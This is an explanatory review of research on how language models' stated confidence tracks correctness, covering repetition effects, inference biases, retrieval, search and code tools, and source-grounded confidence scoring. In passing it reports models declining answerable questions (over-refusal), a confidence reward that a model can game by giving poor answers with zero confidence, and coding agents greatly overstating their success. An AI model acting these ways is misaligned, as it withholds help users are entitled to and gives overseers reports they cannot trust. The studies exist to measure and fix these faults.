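People also trust repeated statements more than they should. In 1977, Hasher and colleagues had students rate 60 plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. The students rated repeated statements as more likely to be true than new ones, whether the statements were true or false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect and usually attribute it to repeated statements being easier to process. *CogBias* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found an average effect of half a standard deviation. The effect occurs even for statements people know to be false.

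In a typical experiment, participants first read statements for some other purpose, such as rating how interesting they are. Minutes or weeks later, they rate the truth of a mixture of old and new statements. The effect of repetition is weaker after a longer interval. If people judge a statement's truth when they first read it, repetition doesn't increase their later rating.

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) ran the same experiment with 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated by GPT-3. They wrote 100 new statements, from the plainly false, such as "Mark Chapman assassinated JFK", to the obscure, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches". Participants rated the statements for truth, interest, importance or sentiment, and later rated them again, sometimes on a different scale. GPT-3 has no memory between prompts,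 so both stages had to be in one prompt.

Earlier exposure to a statement raised its truth ratings in people and in GPT-3, but only when the first rating was for something other than truth. It did not raise ratings of interest, importance or sentiment. If those ratings had also risen, the higher truth ratings might have reflected the mere exposure effect, in which repetition can make things seem better or more important in general.

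In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) reused the statements to test four newer models. Each model acted as a social media user and saw five feeds of four posts. One post appeared in every feed, and the other 15 appeared once. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7. The study collected 336,000 ratings, which gave these differences between repeated and new statements:

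| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Repetition raised truth ratings by about one point in Gemma and Qwen, a large change on a seven-point scale, but by only a tenth of a point in Llama. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings showed no statistically significant change, and its interest ratings seemed slightly lower for repeated statements. A separate analysis put the change in truth rating for a statement GPT-5-nano had rated as neutral between −0.15 and +0.02, so even a small increase is unlikely.

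Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that only Gemma clearly shows the illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. They attribute Qwen's results to mere exposure, because its importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings. The distinction is less clear than this suggests, because in the separate analysis, repetition raised Gemma's ratings of neutral statements by 0.87 for truth and 0.88 for importance at the higher of two randomness settings. The cause also matters less to anyone relying on the truth ratings than whether repetition raised them, which it did.

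The models differ in developer, size and training, so the study doesn't establish why GPT-5-nano resisted repetition. It also doesn't show that large models resist repetition, since all three open models are small and GPT-5-nano is a small version of GPT-5. The surrounding posts also affected ratings. Differences between feeds accounted for about 25% of the variation, as much as differences between the statements themselves.

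The task in these experiments also differs from the one Schuster and colleagues used. A model rating a single claim can recognise that it has seen the claim before and discount the repetition, whereas a model choosing between two tables has to favour one. GPT-5-nano's result therefore doesn't show that it would ignore a repeated table when sources conflict.

### Judging what a text implies

Familiarity from training can affect a model's judgment even when the question is only about the text in the prompt. Researchers study this with natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one statement (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). The answer should not depend on whether the hypothesis is true. For example, "The train stops in Lyon" does not imply "Paris is the capital of France", although the second statement is true.

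*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna et al., 2023) identifies two ways in which models use familiarity when classifying whether a premise implies a hypothesis. The first is attestation bias. If a model's training text probably contained the hypothesis in some form, the model is more likely to classify it as implied, whatever the premise is. A model with this bias might therefore classify the example about Lyon and Paris as a valid inference because it learned in training that the conclusion is true, even though the premise doesn't support it.

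The second, relative frequency bias, is a model's tendency to accept an implication when the premise uses a rarer expression than the hypothesis. This is often right, because specific words are usually rarer than general ones. "Sprint" is rarer than "run", and anyone who sprints also runs. The shortcut fails when the rarer expression does not imply the more common one.

Later studies found both biases again. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models perform considerably worse when the correct answer disagrees with whether they believe the hypothesis. It proposes replacing the premise with versions that the model already believes. For example, to test whether "X is common to Y" implies "X is found in Y", one fills in X and Y so that the first statement is true. If the implication holds, the second statement will also be true, so the model's belief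 in it becomes useful evidence about the implication. This method improved two models' performance and made them less sensitive to attestation bias.

*LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) finds that newer models still rely on word frequency, and that further training on inference examples increases this reliance. In the training examples, as in ordinary language, when one expression follows from another, it tends to be the more frequent of the two. Relying on frequency therefore improves average scores, but the trained models do poorly on examples where it gives the wrong answer.

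Attestation tests depend on what a model has learned about a statement or whether it treats the statement as true, not on how often the statement appeared in its training text, so they don't measure familiarity directly. A model may treat a statement as true because it was well supported, repeated, or both. In either case, this is not evidence that the premise implies the statement. The same problem arises when a model checks whether a document supports a claim, since it may approve a claim it already treats as true even if the document doesn't support it.

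## How retrieval changes the link between confidence and correctness

In the experiments on evidence in the prompt, researchers chose what the model read. In ordinary use, software searches for documents, which may contain the answer, a mistake, or something that only resembles the answer. The accuracy of the model's answer then depends on the search as well as on what the model learned in training.

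### From query to confidence

Retrieval adds several steps between a question and a confidence rating. The model or other software writes a query, and a program called a retriever places the best-matching passages in the prompt. The model answers from these passages and from what it learned in training, then rates its confidence. A poor query can miss the right document, and even a good one can return a passage on the right subject that omits the fact in question. The model can also misread a useful passage, or abandon a correct answer because a passage contradicts it.

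Retrieval can change a model's accuracy and confidence by different amounts. Suppose a model answers 100 questions without retrieval, gets 40 right, and has an average confidence of 55%. With retrieval, it receives a passage containing the answer for 50 of the questions and gets 45 of them right. For the other 50, the passages are on topic but don't contain the answer, and it gets 15 right. Its accuracy rises to 60%, but if it now states 90% confidence every time, the gap between confidence and accuracy doubles from 15 points to 30. The whole gap comes from the 50 failed searches, since the model's confidence matches its 90% accuracy when the search succeeds.

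Retrieval can also narrow the gap. In *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, Chhikara (2026) gave three models questions that require combining several facts and supplied evidence in three steps, mixing passages that supported the answer with distractors. Accuracy rose from 32–44% without evidence to 76–83% after the third step. Each cell in the table gives the ECE of the model's stated confidence, followed by the ECE after a correction that Chhikara fitted to answers given without evidence.

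| Evidence steps | Mistral Small 4 | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.442 / 0.025 | 0.277 / 0.025 | 0.255 / 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.274 / 0.181 | 0.122 / 0.095 | 0.220 / 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.273 / 0.167 | 0.127 / 0.086 | 0.210 / 0.070 |
| 3 | 0.154 / 0.230 | 0.061 / 0.080 | 0.128 / 0.146 |

The correction works well before retrieval but makes calibration worse by the third step. Suppose the model is right 45% of the time when it states 90% confidence without evidence. The correction then lowers 90% to 45%. With good evidence, the model may be right 80% of the time when it states 90%, so the same correction makes its confidence far too low. A developer who calibrates a model without retrieval can't assume it will stay calibrated when it searches.

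This evidence was better than a real search would supply, because every question came with the passages needed to answer it. Even so, the answer changed from right to wrong in 3.6% of the steps, and from wrong to right in 17.7%.

Calibration also depends on the quality of the retriever. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) tests search agents, which are models that decide what to search for, on hard questions using a fixed collection of documents. When GPT-OSS-120B switched from a retriever that matches words to one that compares meanings, its accuracy rose from 29% to 43% and its calibration error fell from 46% to 40%. With the better retriever, GPT-5 was right 70% of the time with a calibration error of 9%, while GPT-4.1 was right 35% of the time with an error of 55%. But GPT-5 found 79% of the documents that held the evidence, against 37% for GPT-4.1, so some of its better calibration may come from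 better searching.

### One helpful passage among ten

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, directly varied the mix of helpful and unhelpful passages. They tested a Llama model in English and a Qwen model in Chinese, each with about 7 billion parameters, on simple factual questions that a single passage can answer. The unhelpful passages resembled the question but did not support the answer. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better). Stated confidence is a single rating, and sample agreement is measured across 16 answers.

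| Passages in the prompt | Stated, English | Agreement, English | Stated, Chinese | Agreement, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.445 | 0.127 | 0.477 | 0.250 |
| 10 unhelpful | 0.139 | 0.192 | 0.441 | 0.261 |
| 1 helpful, 9 unhelpful | 0.208 | 0.026 | 0.119 | 0.078 |
| 5 helpful, 5 unhelpful | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.242 | 0.150 |
| 1 helpful, 19 unhelpful | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.075 |

A single helpful passage greatly improved both measures in both languages, and adding ten unhelpful ones did not undo the improvement. Zhou and colleagues conclude that calibration gets worse when every passage is unhelpful. Their results show this for sample agreement in English, but the change in Chinese was tiny, and the calibration of stated confidence improved in both languages.

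Greater accuracy accounts for much of the benefit of the helpful passage. A model that always reports 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its error rate, so its score improves whenever it makes fewer errors. Qwen's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 41% without passages to 86% with one helpful passage among ten. If it had reported its accuracy in each condition as its confidence in every answer, its Brier scores would have been 0.242 and 0.118. Its actual scores were 0.245 and 0.079. Its confidence was therefore no more useful than a constant without passages, but gave some indication of which answers were right when it had a helpful passage.

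When Qwen was given ten unhelpful passages, the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 40% to 11%, and the share it declined to answer rose from 3% to 36%. It declined about a third of the questions it could answer without passages, which Zhou and colleagues call over-refusal. The Brier scores in the table leave out declined questions, so the row for ten unhelpful passages covers a different set of questions from the other rows.

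The researchers also sorted the questions by how reliably the model could answer them from its own knowledge:

- Without passages, the models were slightly underconfident about the facts they knew best and overconfident about all others.
- With only unhelpful passages, they were strongly overconfident. Accuracy fell on facts they knew well and rose on facts they barely knew.
- With one helpful passage, they were underconfident about most facts but still overconfident about those they had not known at all.

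The rise on barely known facts is surprising, but the way the researchers sorted the questions may explain part of it. A model that happened to do badly on a question during sorting would tend to do better on any later attempt.

The models were underconfident when given a helpful passage, which suggests that their confidence did not fully follow the evidence. Their answers still varied somewhat even though the passage settled the question. Their overconfidence about unknown facts is more worrying, because users most need the search in those cases.

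Training models to say "I don't know" did not reliably fix this. One common method teaches a model to decline questions it cannot answer from its own knowledge. After this training, Qwen declined 68% of the questions it should have answered when given ten unhelpful passages. A method that included passages in the training examples reduced over-refusal. Zhou and colleagues improved results further by measuring the model's uncertainty with and without the passages. When uncertainty was already low without them, they could use that answer and ignore the passages. This prevents bad passages from replacing a correct answer, but a model confident in a popular misconception would also keep its wrong answer when a good passage contradicts it.

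### Related passages that don't contain the answer

A retrieved passage can be relevant but lack the answer, as when an article on a film discusses its cast and budget but never names the director. The *NOVA* study distinguishes four kinds of passage, including this one. Liu and colleagues first measured calibration with real searches of Wikipedia, using four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Average expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the model and retriever.

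They then gave two of the models a passage that supported the correct answer, either alone or with two other passages written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The added passages harmed calibration most when both supported a wrong answer. The models' confidence stayed about the same as with the correct passage alone, even though the evidence now conflicted. Confidence rose when both added passages were merely on the topic, and also when both were unrelated to the question. These passages added no support for the answer, so the increase can't reflect evidence.

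Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that irrelevant text lowered GPT-3.5's stated confidence. Their test gave the model only irrelevant text, while *NOVA* paired it with a passage that answered the question. Irrelevant text may therefore lower a model's confidence when no other text is available and raise it when the irrelevant text appears to add to a good source.

Chhikara's experiment also tested models with incomplete evidence. On HotpotQA, whose questions usually require two passages, accuracy hardly changed between the first and second steps, then rose by 12 to 17 points at the third, when the models had every supporting passage. ECE followed the same pattern, with its second large fall at the third step. The models were better calibrated with complete evidence than with partial evidence, though still overconfident. None of these studies compared models' ratings of whether the text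 was sufficient with their confidence in the answer.

### Training confidence on noisy passages

Liu and colleagues turned their findings into three rules:

1. If passages contradict one another, answer as if there were no passages.
2. If some passages are irrelevant, ignore them.
3. If no passage is helpful, use only internal knowledge.

To train models on these rules, the researchers paired questions from HotpotQA with mixtures of passages whose types they knew. Each model wrote several responses to every question. In each response, it first judged whether each passage could answer the question and whether the passages agreed, then gave an answer and a confidence rating. The researchers kept only responses in which the model judged the passages correctly and applied the right rule. From these, they chose the response to each question whose confidence was closest to 100% if the answer was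 right, or to 0% if it was wrong. About 2,000 examples remained, and they fine-tuned each model on its own responses.

Averaged over the four models and four sets of questions, the results were as follows.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request for confidence | 0.405 | 0.662 |
| The three rules in the prompt | 0.350 | 0.638 |
| Training on answers and confidence only | 0.406 | 0.646 |
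| Full *NOVA* training | 0.296 | 0.730 |

Training on the answers and ratings without the judgments did not improve average ECE, so the gain appears to come from learning to assess the passages. The trained models also judged the usefulness of passages more accurately, by about 10% for two models and 5% for the other two. Calibration also improved on passages from a real retriever, with average ECE falling from 0.49 to 0.30. That is still poor, and nobody has repeated the training on a much larger model.

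The first rule is questionable if confidence should follow the evidence. Liu and colleagues justify it on the grounds that a model can't determine which of two contradictory passages is correct. Sometimes it can, such as when one passage is an official record and the other an anonymous post. Even when it can't, returning to internal knowledge means relying on whatever was common in the training text, so the model would keep a popular misconception whenever its sources disagreed. The rule improves calibration on ordinary questions, where internal knowledge is often right, but it could worsen calibration where the most familiar claim isn't the best supported.

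### Search and code

Agents may search many times and use other tools as well. Shen, Zhu and Chen (2024) reported in *SMARTCAL* that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 were overconfident in their choice of tools. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined whether overconfidence depends on the tool. They tested one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, without tools, with instructions to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning that taught it to use the tool. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter to run code for mathematics problems.

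They measured average stated confidence on the questions that the model got wrong in all three conditions. This keeps the questions fixed, so a change in confidence can't come from a change in which questions the model missed. The confidence columns give these averages, and the last column gives accuracy on all questions without tools and after training.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Told to use it | Trained to use it | Accuracy |
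|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% | 15.5% → 43.1% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% | 18.7% → 27.4% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% | 12.2% → 18.2% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% | 15.7% → 19.8% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% | 63.4% → 77.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while code made it less confident in them. Both changes, measured between the model with no tool and the trained version, were statistically significant. But the agent that used code was still 87% confident in its errors on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, where it got fewer than a fifth of the problems right.

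The two tools were also tested on different subjects. Without tools, the model's confidence in its mathematical errors was already about 97%, which left little room for an increase, while its confidence in its factual errors was lower. Attributing the difference to the tools alone would require an experiment that tested both tools on the same questions.

### Whether search hides its failures

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often stops with an error message. A search engine nearly always returns results, useful or not, and they tend to share words with the query. The model may then become more confident simply because it has searched. Xuan and colleagues propose this as an interpretation and did not test it.

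The *NOVA* results support part of it, since even irrelevant passages raised confidence when a good one was present. Zhou and colleagues' results count against a strong version of it. When all ten passages were unhelpful, Qwen declined to answer far more questions, so a model can sometimes detect that a search has failed. But it remained overconfident on the questions it answered.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested coding agents on 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked agents built on the same models how likely each attempt was to have succeeded. The average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, compared with an actual success rate of 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Working with code is therefore not enough to restrain confidence. However, the agents making the estimates had read-only access, so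 they couldn't see test results, the kind of feedback that Xuan and colleagues consider important.

If the only problem were that failed searches give no sign of failure, a clear sign that a search was incomplete should lower the model's confidence. Data from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) can be used to check this. Sánchez wrote a set of financial documents and 41 questions about them, then ran six frontier models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Fable 5, three times on each question. In one condition, the models received only the documents that contained the answer, and in the other, they had to find those documents among many others.

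With the full set of documents, GPT-5.6-sol used up its search budget on 25 of its 123 attempts and had to answer anyway. It got only 11 of those 25 right, compared with 86 of the other 98. But it stated confidence below 90% on only five of the 123 attempts, so at least 20 of the 25 answers it gave after its budget ran out came with confidence of 90% or more. An obvious sign that the search was unfinished hardly affected the model's stated confidence, which suggests that this confidence depends on the model's habits as well as the feedback it gets.

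Familiarity with the facts can't explain this overconfidence, because Sánchez invented the documents for the test. When GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence, its confidence averaged about 98% in both conditions, but its accuracy was 83% with only the necessary documents and 81% with all of them. Claude Fable 5's confidence was closer to its accuracy. When it stated at least 90% confidence, it averaged 94.5% confidence and 94.8% accuracy with only the necessary documents, and 93.5% confidence and 88.9% accuracy with all of them.

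When the six models gave a wrong answer with a numerical confidence, that confidence was 80% or more in 72% of cases. However, the automatic grading sometimes rejected correct answers because they were in an unexpected format, and a provisional rescoring lowered the share to about half. The test is also small and covers a folder of documents, not the open web.

### When to ask an agent for its confidence

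Some of the overconfidence may arise after the search, when the model writes its answer. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked search agents for their confidence after the last retrieval and again after the answer. The model had seen the same passages both times. In all four versions of Qwen2.5 7B tested, the earlier rating had a lower expected calibration error (ECE), although in some versions the later one was slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

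The later rating also seemed to depend on the earlier one. In cases with wrong answers, the researchers replaced the model's internal activity at the end of the earlier rating with the average activity from cases with right answers. This raised the later rating by up to 0.36 on the digit scale the model used. Doing the same at the end of the answer raised it by at most 0.07. The earlier rating was still in the text when the model gave the later one, so the model may partly have copied it.

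Xu and colleagues then trained both ratings with a reward of $(2q-1)c$, where $c$ is the confidence, kept between 0.1 and 0.9, and $q$ measures how closely the answer matches the key. Compared with ordinary training for correct answers, this reduced average ECE from 0.518 to 0.178 and raised AUROC from 0.552 to 0.712, without lowering accuracy.

This reward encourages a model to report extreme confidence rather than its actual chance of being right. If answers are simply right or wrong and the chance of being right is 60%, the expected reward is $0.2c$, which is highest at the maximum confidence of 90%. At a 40% chance, it is highest at the minimum of 10%. The model thus learns to sort answers into likely and unlikely ones, which fits the results. The ranking improved, but the average Brier score of 0.220 was slightly worse than the roughly 0.211 the agent would get by always reporting its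 accuracy on each set of questions. Rescaling the original agent's confidence achieved an even lower ECE, 0.151, but left the AUROC at 0.538.

Xuan and colleagues had the opposite problem when they tried a reward mathematically the same as the one Guo, Gu and colleagues used to train stated confidence. That reward is highest when confidence equals the chance of being right. It cut the ECE of Xuan and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter search agent on Natural Questions from 0.528 to 0.091, but accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. Under this reward, a wrong answer with zero confidence earns as much as a right answer with zero confidence, so a model can avoid any loss by giving a poor answer and stating zero confidence in it. Xuan and colleagues then designed a reward in which every right answer earns more than every wrong one. It preserved accuracy, at 45.5%, but reduced ECE only to 0.303.

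### Using confidence to decide when to search

Searching takes time and money, so some systems search only when the model's confidence is low. This makes overconfidence more harmful, because when the model has high confidence in a popular mistake, the system won't search for the evidence against it.

Chhikara tested a rule under which the model answers once its confidence reaches 70% and otherwise asks for more evidence. On HotpotQA, Mistral Small 4 was so confident from the start that it took only 0.07 evidence steps per question on average, and it got 42% right. When it always took all three steps, it got 83% right. With corrected confidence, it took 2.44 steps on average and answered only 56% of the questions, 83% of those correctly. On a harder set of questions, it answered only 7%.

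Low confidence also doesn't mean that a search will help. Confidence is an estimate of whether the current answer is right, whereas the decision to search depends on how likely new evidence is to improve it. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) compares the two on three sets of medical questions:

| Questions | Accuracy without retrieval | Change with retrieval (points) | AUROC of confidence |
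|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 80.8% | −1.4 | 0.891 |
| MedQA | 72.2% | +2.4 | 0.781 |
| MedXpertQA | 14.8% | +11.2 | 0.506 |

Retrieval helped most on the questions where the model's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance. Three sets of questions are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern makes sense because a model that has learned little about a subject has little basis for telling which of its answers are wrong, and retrieval can add the most there.

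### Expert confidence in climate statements

Most tests of retrieval score confidence against whether an answer is right. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) uses a standard closer to evidential support. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, labels many statements in its reports with low, medium, high or very high confidence, based on the quality and quantity of the evidence and how far experts agree. Lacombe and colleagues removed the labels from 300 statements and asked models to restore them. This tests whether a model can judge the support for a claim, not whether it is calibrated about its own answers.

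Without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right label 48.7% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three people who weren't climate experts averaged 36.2%. Nearly all the models overestimated the experts' confidence, especially for statements labelled low or medium confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not consistently improve with more reasoning. It scored 41.7% with none, 45.0% with a little, 35.7% with a moderate amount, and 41.7% with the maximum.

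Even the scores without search may be a poor measure of how well models judge evidence, because a statement's wording offers clues to its label. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short program that scored 40.7% by looking for particular words. For example, it assigned high confidence to statements containing "very likely". A small model trained on other labelled statements scored 53.7%, better than any of the large models without search.

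With search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose to 89.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that models judge scientific claims well once they have the right evidence. But the statements are sentences from public reports, which print each statement's label in brackets after it. The researchers' dataset, which pairs every statement with its label, is also public, and they do not report blocking either source. A search for a statement's wording could therefore return its label, and the model would only have to copy it.

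The size of the improvement also suggests copying. The boundary between medium and high confidence is a matter of judgment, and Lacombe and colleagues acknowledge that even climate experts might not do well on the task. It would be surprising if a model matched the IPCC's choice almost nine times in ten by weighing the studies independently, but it could easily do so if it found the sentence. We can't tell which happened without a record of the pages the models retrieved. A better test would block the reports, the dataset and pages that quote them, leaving only the underlying studies, or use statements from a report the IPCC has not yet published.

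## Tying confidence to the sources that support a claim

A search agent can state high confidence even when its search has failed. A system can calculate confidence from the sources instead of asking the model for a rating.

### From sources to a probability

Attribution-grounded confidence takes five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that a reader could check one at a time.
2. Find sources for each claim, including any that contradict it.
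3. Judge whether each source supports the claim.
4. Weigh the verdicts by the reliability of the sources, counting copies of one source only once.
5. Convert the result into a probability, and correct it using claims already known to be true or false.

Suppose a model answers that a bridge opened in 1932 and that Mary Lind designed it. A search finds that the city register and a newspaper, which got their information independently, both give 1932. Six travel sites name Lind, but five of them copied the sixth. Before the search, each claim has a 50% chance of being true. The register and the newspaper each state a claim of this kind 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. For the original travel site, the figures are 65% and 35%. The software that judges whether a source supports a claim is right 90% of the time.

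The register earns a verdict of "supports" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 if the claim is true, and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 if it is false. The verdict therefore multiplies the odds by 0.74/0.26, or 2.85. With a perfect judge it would multiply them by 4. In general,

$$\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}=\text{prior odds}\times\prod_{g}\frac{P(v_g\mid\text{true})}{P(v_g\mid\text{false})}$$

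where $v_g$ is the verdict on a group $g$ of pages that share one origin.

| Claim | Pages | Separate origins | Odds | Probability | Probability if every page counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932 | 2 | 2 | 8.10 | 89% | 89% |
| Mary Lind designed it | 6 | 1 | 1.63 | 62% | 95% |

Counting every page would make the weaker claim look like the stronger one. If the two claims are independent, the chance that both are right is 55%. But a single score for the whole answer wouldn't show how much more likely the date is to be right than the name.

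The last step is necessary because the assumed rates will never be exactly right. If claims with a calculated probability of 89% are true only 80% of the time, the system should report 80%.

None of the systems described below carries out all five steps, and none checks whether its sources copied one another, which is hard to automate because software can miss reworded copies.

### Whether a claim is supported and whether it is true

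Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, present a method called FRANQ. They call a claim faithful if the retrieved passages imply it. A faithful claim can be false because the passage is wrong, or because the model picked the wrong name from it. An unfaithful claim can be true because the model learned it in training. FRANQ estimates the two cases separately:

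$$P(\text{true})=P(\text{faithful})\,P(\text{true}\mid\text{faithful})+P(\text{unfaithful})\,P(\text{true}\mid\text{unfaithful})$$

A small model called AlignScore estimates how likely the claim is to be faithful to the passages in the prompt. The method also estimates how likely the claim is to be true if it is faithful, and how likely if it is unfaithful. For long answers, the faithful estimate uses the probability of the claim's tokens with the passages in the prompt, and the unfaithful estimate uses the probability of the same tokens with the passages removed. For short answers, both estimates use the agreement between sampled answers. Isotonic regression then fits the faithful estimate to labelled faithful claims and the unfaithful estimate to labelled unfaithful ones.

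For example, one model generated the claim that the best time to harvest chestnuts is during their 10-to-30-day ripening window. The passage included the window but not the claim that it was the best time, and the claim's AlignScore faithfulness score was 0.61. If the other two estimates were 0.95 and 0.80, the result would be 0.61 × 0.95 + 0.39 × 0.80 = 0.89.

Claims that the sources don't support are often true. In long answers by a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 91% of the claims were true, but the source passages supported only 37% of them. A checker that rejected every unsupported claim would mostly reject true ones. The gap between the two percentages is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the prompt told the model to take half of its details from its own knowledge.

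On these long answers, calibration with labelled claims reduced FRANQ's ECE from 0.44 to between 0.02 and 0.03. However, about 94% of the claims that annotators could verify were true, so reporting 94% confidence for every claim would also give an ECE close to zero. FRANQ's AUROC was only about 0.64. On short questions, its AUROC averaged 0.802, compared with 0.792 for the best measure of sample agreement alone, so checking the passages added little.

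### How reliable the judges are

Judging whether a passage supports a claim is difficult even for people. When two annotators independently labelled 100 claims from the Llama answers, they agreed on whether the passages supported the claim 78% of the time and on whether the claim was true 87% of the time. Fadeeva and colleagues also used a version of GPT-4o with web search to label claims. About 90% of its "true" labels were correct, but only about 40% of its "false" or "unverifiable" labels were, so people rechecked every claim it had labelled false or unverifiable.

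A judge can also share the biases of the model it checks. If both were trained on much the same text, attestation bias may lead the judge to approve a popular misconception for the same reason the first model stated it.

Such a bias would also undermine the calculation for the bridge. The register and the newspaper are independent, but if the judge already treats 1932 as the bridge's opening year, it may approve both sources regardless of their content. The two verdicts would then be weaker evidence than two independent verdicts. Researchers could measure the bias by comparing a judge's errors on familiar claims and on claims about invented people.

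### When the source is wrong

A perfect judge would still approve a claim that accurately repeats a false source. To test this, Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite half of the retrieved passages to include plausible errors, such as a changed date or name. In a separate test, they replaced half of the passages with unrelated ones.

The table shows how well each score ordered the Llama model's short answers from most to least trustworthy. A value of 1 means a perfect order, and 0 means an order no better than random.

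| Score | Half the passages unrelated | Half the passages false |
|---|---|---|
| Support from the passages (AlignScore) | 0.234 | −0.028 |
| Answer probability without the passages | 0.220 | 0.412 |
| Sample agreement (semantic entropy) | 0.537 | 0.447 |
| FRANQ | 0.553 | 0.478 |

When passages contained errors, their support for a claim was useless for judging whether it was true. FRANQ did better because the researchers changed it for this test. For claims faithful to the passages, the changed version used the probability the model gave the answer without the passages, which the researchers had found to work best when sources are false. Someone using FRANQ on real searches would not know in advance which version to choose.

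The change also protects against false sources by relying on what the model learned in training. This works for errors that GPT-4o has just invented, because the model is unlikely to have seen them before, but it would not work for a source that repeats a popular misconception. Weighing sources by their record of accuracy, as in the fourth step above, would avoid this reliance on training, but FRANQ treats all passages as equally reliable.

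### Using counts to decide when to search

Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, use counts from training text to decide when a model needs more evidence. Their system searches in two situations:

$$\text{average frequency of names in the question}<1000\qquad\text{or}\qquad\min_{(h,t)}\mathrm{cooc}(h,t)<1$$

It applies the first test before the model answers. After each sentence, a small model extracts the pairs of names that the sentence connects, and the system counts the stretches of about 1,000 tokens in which both names appear. If a pair never appears together, the system searches and the model rewrites the sentence.

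In one case, the system had to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The film's title was rare, so the system searched immediately, and the model correctly named the director as Xawery Żuławski. It then invented a mother called Anna Żuławski. His name and hers never appear together in the training text, so the system searched again and found the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

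On 1,000 questions that require combining facts, OLMo-2 13B answered 41.7% correctly with this system and 29.7% with the best alternative, which searches when the model's own probabilities suggest uncertainty. The counts also helped models whose training text is private. GPT-5-chat scored 59.7% using counts from OLMo's training text and 51.0% with the best alternative. Min and colleagues explain that large training sets overlap heavily because they draw on the same web pages, books and encyclopedias.

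That overlap also limits what the counts can confirm. If the model learned a claim from the same pages that the system counts, finding the names together there is not independent evidence for the claim. Copied pages have less effect here than they would on a score that rises with every page, because the system only checks whether the count is zero, but this also means that a single false page is enough for a claim to pass.

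Min and colleagues acknowledge that two names can appear together without having the relation given in the model's output. They examined false sentences from wrong answers by OLMo-2 7B, and the second test flagged 95 of 183 on one set of questions and 95 of 202 on another. In 59% to 68% of the false sentences it missed, the names did appear together, but the sentence gave the wrong relation between them.

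Requiring the exact phrase that links the two names raised the share of false sentences flagged to 77–81%. It also increased the number of searches by 39–51%, while accuracy rose by only 2.1 to 2.4 percentage points. A stricter test flags more sentences of every kind, so detection would improve somewhat even if the extra sentences were picked at random.

Like the correction based on popularity, this method fails on popular falsehoods. The pages that repeat a falsehood contain both names, so the method would not prompt a search.

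### Scoring claims without sources

Other methods also score individual claims but consult only the model. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, split each answer into claims of at most 15 words and calculate

$$\mathrm{conf}(c)=\alpha\,\mathrm{freq}(c)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{ver}(c)$$

Here $\mathrm{freq}(c)$ is the share of repeated answers that contain the claim, and $\mathrm{ver}(c)$ is the model's stated confidence in it or the average probability of its tokens. If 8 of 10 answers contain a claim, the model's confidence in it is 0.9, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, then the score is 0.85. A final step calibrates the scores on labelled claims. The procedure's first and last steps match those of attribution-grounded confidence, but between them it uses more output from the same model instead of sources.

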